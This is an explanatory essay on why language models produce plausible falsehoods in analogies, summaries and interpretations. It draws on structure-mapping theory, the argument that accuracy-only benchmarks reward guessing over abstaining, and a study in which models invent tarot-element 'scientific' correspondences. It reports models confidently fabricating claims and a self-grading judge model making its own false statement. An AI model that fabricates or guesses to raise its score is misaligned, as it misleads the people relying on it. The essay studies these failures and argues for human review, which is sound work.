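# Plausible falsehoods in AI-generated metaphors, analogies, summaries and interpretations, and the case for human oversight

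## What abstract and figurative generation is

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models, and people ask them for much more than facts. A teacher might ask for an analogy that explains electric current to thirteen-year-olds, and a journalist might ask for a two-paragraph summary of a clinical trial. Others ask what a friend's silence means or whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe. People also ask image generators to depict justice or grief.

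Abstract or figurative content is output that conveys an idea through metaphor, analogy, summary, interpretation or symbolic image, rather than only reporting particular facts. It can be fluent and convincing but wrong. Anyone can check a date in a reference book, but it may take a specialist to spot a bad analogy, and a guess about a friend's motives can't be looked up.

### How a model writes

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. At each point in that text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to shrink a penalty:

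penalty = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that token 0.01. Developers then use sample answers and people's ratings to fine-tune the same weights towards replies that raters judge more helpful, harmless or honest.

After training, the model's weights stay fixed. When a user types a request, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. After "The heart works like a", "pump" should get a high probability and "ladder" a very low one. A setting called temperature controls how often the rule picks a token other than the most likely one, so raising it makes the prose more varied and less predictable.

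The same loop produces a statement of a boiling point, a metaphor for grief and an opinion about a contract. No step in it checks the finished sentence against the facts. Lin warns, though, against concluding that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", because the product may combine the model with search engines, databases and filters. GeneGPT, an early system that gave a language model access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

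Lin observes that this remedy, pairing a model with an automatic evaluator, works best where explicit criteria exist for scoring the output, and less well where people dispute the criteria. For example, a reader can check a claim about what a gene does against a database, but it is much less clear what they could consult to check whether an analogy is sound.

### Facts, figures of speech and readings

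A factual report is accurate if it matches how things are. In *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) contrast objective sentences, such as "Water boils at 100 °C", with subjective language, whose meaning depends on feelings, opinions or perspective. They count metaphor as subjective because its meaning is not literal.

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. An analogy explains an unfamiliar thing (the target) by comparing it to a familiar one (the source) whose parts are related in a similar way. Many metaphors are compressed analogies, so the distinction between the two isn't sharp.

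An abstractive summary restates a longer text in new words, whereas an extractive summary copies sentences from it. A summary is judged first against its source. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) draws on earlier surveys to distinguish two ways a summary can fail this test. It may contradict the source, for example by dating the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019. Or it may add something the source neither supports nor rules out, such as a claim that China has already begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The addition could be true, but a reader cannot tell from the source alone. Šekrst also reports a finding that summarisation models tend to stray further from the source as their summaries become more abstractive.

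An interpretation is a claim about what a text, a person's behaviour or an experience means, and more than one interpretation may be defensible. Song and colleagues point out that the people who label data for such tasks often disagree, so there is no single correct answer to score a model against. An interpretation can still be poor, for example if it ignores half of the letter it is meant to explain.

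### Structure-mapping: the atom and the solar system

The standard account of how analogies work comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, whose *Structure-Mapping* (1983) starts from the observation that a good analogy does not need much overall resemblance. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to provide power, and their differences in size and shape don't matter.

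Gentner separates attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). To understand "the atom is like the solar system", a person first pairs up the objects, the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. Three rules then decide what else crosses over:

1. Drop the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
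2. Try to keep the relations.
3. Among the relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system, in which some relations cause or constrain others. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

The third rule explains a contrast that the second cannot. The sun is more massive than a planet, and it is also hotter than a planet. Both are relations, and they have the same form. Yet "more massive than" carries over to the nucleus and the electron, and "hotter than" does not. The reason lies in the physics that ties the other relations together. With F for the size of the force, m for mass, a for acceleration and R for distance:

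F = G · m(sun) · m(planet) / R² = m(sun) · a(sun) = m(planet) · a(planet)

The sun and the planet exert equal force on each other, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet goes round the sun. If the planet were heavier, the sun would go round the planet. A parallel equation holds for the atom, with electric charges replacing the masses in the expression for the force. Mass still determines acceleration, so it matters in both systems. Temperature appears in neither equation, so the analogy does not carry over the relation "hotter than".

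Gentner's rules use only the form of what a person knows about the source to generate candidate conclusions about the target. Whether those conclusions are plausible is, in Gentner's words, "a separate matter". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise describes analogy as a form of induction whose conclusions are not guaranteed to be true, so someone has to check that they fit together, do not contradict what is already known about the target and, where there is a goal, are relevant to that goal.

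In the analogy between the atom and the solar system, "revolves around" passes all three of Gentner's rules and is central to the system of relations, but it is false. As the University of Illinois explains in *Why do Atoms Look Like the Solar System?*, electrons have no exact locations or trajectories and exist around the nucleus in a kind of probability cloud. A false mapping is a correspondence like this, which an analogy or metaphor suggests but which does not hold. Readers easily discard stray details like colour or heat, but the most dangerous false mappings can be the relations that make a comparison feel right. Even with this textbook analogy, many students struggle without help to see which aspects they should attend to, according to teaching material from the Royal Society of Chemistry.

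### Four ways to mislead

A false detail is the simplest case. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set for errors in scientific text, gives the example "mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration". The sentence sounds like a biology textbook, but respiration actually breaks glucose down. The error is hard to notice, but a reader can confirm it with a single lookup.

An analogy's mapping can be false even when every sentence about the source is true. Planets follow precise orbits, but a reader who sees an atom compared to a solar system may wrongly infer that electrons do too, though the text may never state this.

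Overgeneralisation is drawing a conclusion broader than the evidence or text behind it. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in two hundred men over sixty, and a summary says that "the drug lowers blood pressure". The summary contains no invented details, but it omits the participants' sex and age and changes "lowered" to "lowers", so a woman of thirty may think the result applies to her.

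An unsupported interpretation also goes beyond its evidence, by moving from what happened to a claim about what it means. For example, a user writes that she has cancelled dinner with a friend twice this month, and a chatbot replies that she is afraid of intimacy. She might be, but she might also have cancelled because of a new job. Šekrst's working definition of hallucination, taken from earlier research, covers this case because it explicitly includes opinions and subjective assessments that go beyond what the available data supports.

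This list does not include literal falsehood. When Romeo says that Juliet is the sun, he means that she appears above him and brings him hope. As Gentner remarks, he does not mean that she is yellow, hot or gaseous. Similarly, "She's a giraffe" is literally false but can accurately convey that a woman is tall. Accuracy here depends on the claim that a competent reader takes away. A checker who looked only at the literal wording would flag the line about Juliet, which misleads nobody, and could pass a page of true statements about planets that leaves a student believing that electrons travel in orbits. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) similarly observes that AI systems can mislead through metaphor or oversimplification even where scientists agree, and adds that human science communicators have long had the same problem.

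### The quarrel over "hallucination"

Researchers first used "hallucination" for image-generating systems whose pictures contained distorted or invented objects, and later extended it to text. Shao defines it, as is typical now, as output that appears plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information. Many people who study the phenomenon dislike the word.

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object to the term "hallucination" as clinicians and public health researchers. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the term for when some patients with dementia or brain injury fill gaps in memory with false details they do not recognise as false. They concede that fewer people understand this word.

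It has a worse problem, which is that technical writers have since given it incompatible meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) comes close to reversing this. There a confabulation is an output that stays wrong whatever one changes at the time of use. Errors that occur although the model has the relevant information go by the name "semantic illusion", after the way people answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (It was Noah's ark.)

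The other proposed term is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for talk that is indifferent to truth. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that the term fits a chatbot's output even when that output is true. Macbeth hallucinates a dagger because his normally reliable eyesight fails him, whereas a chatbot, on this view, has no comparable link to the world that could fail. The article also argues that "hallucination" misinforms the public, encourages people to treat chatbots as persons and shifts blame away from those who build and use them.

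Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, rejects all three words because each implies a human trait, perception in one case and a speaker's stance towards the truth in the others. The objection has some force against "bullshit", and the Scientific American article partly concedes it, saying that to treat ChatGPT as a partner in conversation may be "a bit of a pretense". "Bullshit" also fits true and false output equally well, so it is of little help to someone who has to sort one from the other.

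Most people still use the word "hallucination." The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) calls it a term of art, with a technical meaning that has little to do with the human experience, and used that way it does little harm. In this sense, a hallucination is output that seems sound but is false or unsupported by its source. Individual studies often define it more narrowly.

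### The argument for checking first

The case against using these systems unsupervised can take the form of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models produce plausible falsehoods.
2. Abstract or figurative form makes those falsehoods hard to check.
3. Readers often miss them.
4. In some uses, a falsehood that gets through does serious harm.
5. Therefore, in those uses, a competent check must come before the output takes effect.

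Like the fourth premise, the conclusion covers only high-stakes uses, those in which a wrong output can seriously affect someone's learning, mental health, liberty or legal rights. It doesn't apply to someone who wants a metaphor for a birthday card. *Analogy Generation by Prompting Large Language Models*, a 2022 study of an early OpenAI model, already called for careful evaluation before any practical use of such systems, such as in education.

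The third premise is about people. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest one possible mechanism for it, which they call "linguistic pareidolia". People perceive an understanding mind behind coherent and responsive text, just as they see faces in clouds, and knowing that a computer wrote the text may not prevent this.

In the conclusion, a "competent check" means human oversight, which is review by a person with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or reject an output before it takes effect. A physics teacher who has ten seconds to review each analogy does not meet that standard, nor does a clerk who may read a report but not send it back. Smith and colleagues also recommend direct human oversight in medicine, and they argue for it by analogy. They compare the model to the brain's left hemisphere, confabulating without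 the right hemisphere to correct it, and the human reviewer to the missing right hemisphere. Readers have to decide which relations carry over in this analogy as well.

Two technical measures might reduce the reviewer's work. One is abstention, in which a model declines to answer or says it does not know. This would bear on the first premise by preventing some falsehoods. The other is interpretability, the use of methods that explain a model's output from its internal computations. It bears on the second premise because it could give a reviewer evidence about an answer beyond its wording.

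## Why plausible falsehoods arise

Models reproduce some of the falsehoods in their training text, such as popular misconceptions. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. In their opening example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

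The first part of their argument explains why pretraining produces such errors, and the second why later training fails to remove them.

### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with classifying a given text as valid or not, a type of yes-or-no problem that researchers have studied for decades. They show that any language model can also be used as a classifier, and that a model that classifies badly must, under certain conditions, also make errors when it writes. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction because it turns a question about one problem into a question about another.

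Take all plausible texts (a finite number, for simplicity) and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The training text comes entirely from V. Now build an exam for the classifier. Half of its items come from the same distribution as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. To classify an item, look up the probability that the language model assigns to it, and answer "valid" if this is greater than 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

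error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes belongs to E. The misclassification rate is the share of the exam that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's texts and the share of genuine texts that the classifier would call valid.

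The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts an error, that text has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in the model's own writing but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate. Suppose instead that the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of genuine writing. If δ is close to zero, the classifier would also reject about a tenth of the model's output. There are only |V| valid texts, and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they fill only a small part of that tenth and the rest must be errors.

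An example with birthdays shows how strong the bound can be. A model that has learned that N people each have a birthday, but has no information about the dates, treats all 365 dates as equally likely for each person. Each statement therefore has a probability of 1/(365N). There are 364N false statements, so the threshold is 1/(364N). Every statement falls slightly below it, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true items on the exam, a misclassification rate of 1/2. Since δ is zero and |V|/|E| is 1/364, the error rate must be at least 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

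A model can avoid falsehoods despite the bound if δ is large. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest. But pretraining tends to shrink δ because it minimises a penalty. The penalty is at a minimum only when no small rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce it, and δ is exactly the rate at which one such rescaling would change it. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

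The result therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, which tend to be calibrated. Developers may train a model further until it is no longer calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that a model can decline to answer.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most where no pattern separates true statements from false ones. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that for random, unrelated facts like this, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained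 model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. A naturalist who has caught many species only once can expect that there are many more she has not caught. Similarly, a large share of facts that appear only once suggests a large share that never appear. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) present a later version of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and report that follow-up experiments largely support this relationship.

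Besides rarity, the way a model processes text can cause errors. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The model processes the word in tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter, which makes it hard to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

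Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. This is probably a better explanation than rarity for the false claim that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun, because many school texts compare the atom to the solar system.

### Exams that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers could in principle train a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores.

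Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, replies that do not help the user in a meaningful way score 3 or 4, which would probably include "I don't know", while fair replies with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations score 5 or 6.

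Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. The 2026 paper gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini wins. If each wrong answer cost a point, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, then

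expected score of answering = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2). If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Under ordinary grading, a wrong answer loses no points, so the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

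In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is the score it would have received for declining every question.

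The first part of the argument is more secure because it is a theorem, while the second is a claim about how developers respond to test scores. The experiment changed the instructions given to finished models without retraining any. It shows that grading can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how much of today's hallucination is due to grading.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides some evidence that rewards in training matter. It concerns output that is factually incorrect and unsupported by the training data. Its method gives models an all-or-nothing reward that depends on whether retrieved documents support the answer. This reduced the hallucination rate in open-ended writing by 39.3% without making the models worse at mathematics, programming or following instructions, but the method needs documents to check the answer against.

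### Without an answer key

This argument depends on being able to divide texts into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they sidestep the difficulty of defining a hallucination when a reply makes several vague claims. They count a biography as an error if it contains even one minor falsehood. Their definition also excludes mistakes that depend on unstated context, such as an answer about mobiles when a user asks about phones but means landlines. They do not discuss metaphors or analogies, so applying their argument to abstract content is an inference.

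The theorem would still hold if a group of physics teachers sorted every possible analogy for electric current into acceptable and unacceptable ones. But they might learn very little from it, because the bound subtracts |V|/|E|, the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable answers. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. There may be as many acceptable metaphors for grief as bad ones, which would make the ratio 1. Twice the misclassification rate of a calibrated model cannot exceed 1, so the bound would then be zero or less and would not rule out a model that makes no errors. This fits the common impression that it is hard to write a false metaphor for a birthday card. Explaining a contract clause is probably more like the birthday question, because far fewer readings are defensible, although nobody has counted them.

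The result about facts that appear once doesn't carry over directly to analogies either. It assumes that each fact is random, but a good analogy shares a system of relations with its target, and a model could learn that pattern. Interpreting a person's life, however, can require facts that the model doesn't have. The reason a particular user cancelled dinner twice this month appears nowhere in the training text and may not appear in her message. If it doesn't, a calibrated model can only draw on the reasons people usually have, so "she is afraid of intimacy" is a guess, much like guessing a stranger's birthday.

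A more basic problem with the scoring rule is that it needs c, the probability that the answer is right. For factual questions, a tester can collect the answers to which a model assigned 60% and count how many were correct. If a user asks what a friend's silence means, the tester may have no way to establish which answers are correct. The tester could instead define c as the probability that most of a panel of experts would accept the answer. That would give c a clear meaning, but it would measure approval rather than correctness, and the panel may approve a polished analogy whose false mapping it has overlooked.

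When a task has no answer key, people or models usually grade replies by how good they seem. A chatbot that replies "I can't think of an analogy that would not mislead your pupils" would probably be rated below one that offers the solar system. The pressure to answer rather than decline is therefore likely to be at least as strong for abstract content as for facts, although none of these experiments measured it. A model could also be honest without declining, for example by asking what happened before the friend went quiet, or by offering two readings and saying what would distinguish them. Kalai and colleagues concede that their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" do not cover such replies.

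### Abstract words and human associations

Abstract subject matter is hard to grade, and it might also cause errors. In an early study, *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023) prompted 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 2,500 New York Times tweets and hired crowd workers to mark invented people, places, numbers and acronyms in the output. They scored each prompt's concreteness by averaging published ratings of its words, from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete). More concrete prompts were associated with fewer errors, mainly fewer invented numbers and acronyms.

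They called the study preliminary, and its models are now long out of date. It also measured how concrete the prompt was, not how concrete the answer was, and a more concrete prompt may contain more of the answer. In their example, a model wrongly describes the ships in the Boston Tea Party as British-owned, then corrects this after they reword the question to ask which American merchant owned one of the ships. A companion study of 75,000 passages, *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), sorted errors into six types, all about particulars such as dates, places and quotations, so a bad analogy would not have fitted any of them.

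Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, studied abstract words such as "justice", which, unlike "cat", do not refer to something people can see and touch. According to one family of psychological theories, people build the meaning of such words from bodily experience, feelings and social life. To find out whether language models do something similar, the researchers repeated two psychology experiments, originally run with people, on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

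Both experiments use property generation, in which the participant sees a word and lists the properties, situations or associations that come to mind. In the first, each model did this ten times for each of 293 abstract nouns, listing four items each time. Another model then sorted the items into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and mere association with other words. Human coders re-sorted part of the output and got nearly the same results. The second experiment used 236 abstract and 119 concrete words, with five items per word and different categories.

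The researchers then compared models with people, word by word. If people mention feelings more often for "hope" than for "theory", a model that resembles them should too. They measured this with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 if the model's frequencies rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and 0 if the two show no tendency to rise and fall together. They averaged r over the four categories and compared the average with the correlation expected between two separate groups of people.

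| Words | Best model (r) | Agreement among people (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, first experiment | 0.375 | 0.974 |
| Abstract, second experiment | 0.361 | 0.909 |
| Concrete, second experiment | 0.531 | 0.920 |

(The paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. Its main text gives 0.33 instead of 0.361, and one appendix puts human agreement on concrete words at 0.968.)

In the first experiment, all the models, including the three leading commercial ones, listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. Larger models were no closer to people. Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 0.373, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.264. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

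The gap between models and humans is wider for abstract words than for concrete ones, but the figures from Chlapanis and colleagues don't support their conclusion that it is specific to abstract concepts. Every model did better on concrete words, yet those scores ranged only from 0.29 to 0.53. The best of them was 0.39 below human agreement, compared with 0.55 for abstract words.

The models seem to have the relevant information. When the researchers asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion and colour, the best model reached an r of 0.76. The paper puts human agreement on this task at about 0.89 in one place and about 0.78 in another. So a model can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but it does not bring up emotion unprompted where people would.

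This finding does not measure error, since a list such as "law", "court" and "fairness" for "justice" contains nothing false. It bears on figurative writing only by inference. Readers interpret a metaphor through their associations with its terms, so a model whose associations differ from theirs may produce a metaphor that reads well but conveys something unintended.

Models appear to do more than shuffle word associations, contrary to what is often called the "stochastic parrot" view. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models without giving any examples. They chose rules that made correct output look unlike ordinary text, so that a model relying only on which words usually occur together should fail. Some models did much better than others, but overall the output shifted in the direction the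 rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Familiar wording still strongly influenced the output. Zimmerman and colleagues also point out that plausible output doesn't reveal how it was produced. A fluent analogy may rest on a grasp of the relations involved or on a habit of putting certain words together, and the reader cannot tell which from the wording.

### Saying less

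"Abstract" can also mean less specific, and in this sense more abstract statements are safer. Anyone born in London was born in England, so "Alan Turing was born in England" can't be less probable than "Alan Turing was born in London". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use this to reduce factual errors in long answers. They cite a February 2023 demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard, which included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures had been taken nearly two decades earlier, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value. The less specific claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been true.

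Their method, selective abstraction, has four stages:

1. The model writes an answer in the usual way.
2. It splits the answer into single claims. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains claims about her nationality, her profession and her date of birth.
3. It gives a confidence score for each claim. If a score is below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions, such as "born in July 1897" and then "born in 1897", and scores those as well. It keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
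4. It rewrites the surviving claims as continuous text.

To measure what the reader loses, Goren and colleagues ask how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

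They tested five models on requests for biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas, and used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia. A higher threshold means fewer errors but less information, so they compared methods across all thresholds, using the area under the curve of error against information retained. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, selective abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Compared with a simpler method in which the model freely rewrites each doubtful claim, the average reduction was 7% to 8%.

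Human and AI judges generally preferred the less specific answers, but "1897" is less useful to a reader who needs Earhart's exact date of birth. The method also depends on the model's confidence scores, so it leaves a false claim unchanged if the score is high. Goren and colleagues warn against treating the result as verified fact. For high-stakes settings, they recommend source checks and, where the subject requires expertise, human review.

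They measured only factual text, because other kinds of writing may have no ground truth. The idea still seems to extend to some analogies. "Attraction holds the electron near the nucleus, as it holds a planet near the sun" is true, and it carries over less of the solar system than "the electron orbits the nucleus". Interpretations, though, may become too vague to be useful. A chatbot could tell the user who cancelled two dinners that something may be making those evenings difficult. That is safer than telling her she is afraid of intimacy, but she probably knew it already.

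Leaving out detail can also make a claim more likely to be false. The summary of the blood-pressure trial omitted the participants' age and sex, so its claim covered a broader group of people than the trial did. Selective abstraction avoids this by keeping the subject of a claim fixed and making only what is claimed about it less specific.

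## Tests that ask models to join distant ideas

An analogy depends on shared relations, but a user can ask a model to join two ideas that have almost nothing in common. The honest reply may be that they don't fit together, but a model that has learned to answer whenever it can may invent a connection. *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sato, 2025) tried to provoke this by asking models to join the periodic table and tarot cards.

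### The periodic table and the tarot deck

A tarot deck has 78 cards, which fortune-tellers lay out in patterns called spreads. Twenty-two of them, the Major Arcana, have names such as The Fool and The Magician, and the rest belong to four suits, including Wands and Cups. In Sato's main prompt, the user wants to fuse the periodic table with tarot into a scientific prediction method and asks where to start building the theory. In a control prompt of almost the same length, a user interested in both subjects asks for an analysis of their similarities and differences. A third prompt joins two distant ideas that do fit together. The user asks which technical factors matter when combining traditional crafts with aperiodic tilings, which are patterns that cover a surface without repeating at regular intervals.

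The theory behind these prompts is conceptual blending, which Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner developed to explain how people combine ideas. As Sato explains in *The Way We Prompt* (2025), a blend starts from "input spaces", here chemistry and tarot. A "generic space" holds what the inputs share, and a "blended space" holds the new combination. Three operations build the blend. Composition combines parts of the inputs, for example by pairing hydrogen with The Fool. Completion fills gaps from background knowledge, such as the custom of laying cards out in a spread. Elaboration develops the result further, perhaps until the spread foretells a chemical reaction. None of these operations tests whether the blend is true, which wouldn't matter in a fantasy novel. Sato suggests that people tend to discard blends that make no sense, whereas models complete them. The experiment had no human participants,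 so it tests only the claim about models.

Sato gave the fusion prompt to six models, three times each, in a new chat every time. OpenAI's o3 then rated each of the 18 replies five times, from 0 (entirely factual and grounded) to 10 ("pure hallucination or speculation"), and supported each rating with examples from the text. Five of the models also answered the other two prompts twice each, which brought the totals to 38 replies and 190 ratings.

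| Model | Fusion with tarot | Comparison only | Tilings and crafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.07 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| o3 | 4.67 | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4o | 5.53 | 3.40 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.87 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 7.73 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.20 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings on the fusion prompt were mostly 2s and 3s, while one of DeepSeek-R1's replies received a 9.

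The high-scoring replies were full of invented correspondences. GPT-4o's reply proposed combining elements into a "molecular prophecy". DeepSeek's included "The World as Uranium", and DeepSeek-R1's suggested predicting the formation of table salt by drawing The Emperor for sodium and The Hanged Man for chlorine. The pairings of cards and elements were also arbitrary. GPT-4o matched The Magician with carbon, DeepSeek-R1 matched it with hydrogen, and DeepSeek matched it with carbon in one part of its reply and helium in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply called such a scientific method "problematic", because science cannot test how tarot is supposed to work, and offered a symbolic system instead.

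### What the scores measure

All five models that answered both prompts scored higher on the fusion prompt than on the comparison prompt. The gap is hard to dismiss for DeepSeek, whose fusion ratings were all 6 or more and whose comparison ratings were all 3 or 4. The differences between models are much less certain, because each model's 15 ratings come from only three replies and Sato's significance tests treat them as 15 separate observations. GPT-4o's three replies to the fusion prompt averaged 7.0, 6.6 and 3.0, and the third scored below its average on the comparison prompt. Ratings of the same reply also varied. When o3 rated one of its own replies five times, it gave 7, 6, 5, 7 and 3.

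Having o3 mark its own work is an obvious weakness, and Sato acknowledges that someone still needs to check the scores against human judgement. At least one of o3's justifications is itself a plausible falsehood. DeepSeek's answer included the claim that many tarot cards have ties to alchemy, with "The Star as Aqua Regia" as an example. The reason o3 gave for marking this down was that aqua regia, a mixture of two acids, was "discovered long after tarot iconography was fixed". European alchemists described the mixture in about 1300, more than a century before the first known tarot cards. Even so, o3 may well have been right to reject DeepSeek's claim.

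More fundamentally, the scale treats speculation and falsehood as degrees of the same thing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both linked the alkali metals, which are highly reactive, to the suit of Wands, which stands for energy and action. Gemini's reply scored 2 or 3 and DeepSeek-R1's scored 9. Much of the difference comes from framing. Gemini presented its links as possibilities in a symbolic game, whereas DeepSeek-R1 presented a method with "scientific rigor" and recommended publishing the results. It is reasonable to penalise DeepSeek-R1's framing, but a pairing that the model openly labels as made up hardly counts as a hallucination.

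The user had asked for speculation. In its own reply, o3 went along with the idea but told the user to test the finished method against coin flips, with about 150 questions in each group. A user who ran that test would probably find that the method doesn't work. As judge, o3 counted the proposed test among the reply's logical leaps and gave it a 6. By contrast, DeepSeek's statement about The Star is a claim about history, which the user had not asked it to invent.

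The experiment also cannot show that the distance between the two ideas caused the high scores, because the fusion prompt is worded as if a scientific method based on tarot were possible and the comparison prompt is not. Such an assumption can affect answers even without any fusion. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", from pieces of real ones and asked six small open models about them. The models treated these inventions as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. A better control for Sato's experiment would keep the fusion and drop the false assumption, for example by asking for a card game that teaches the periodic table with tarot imagery.

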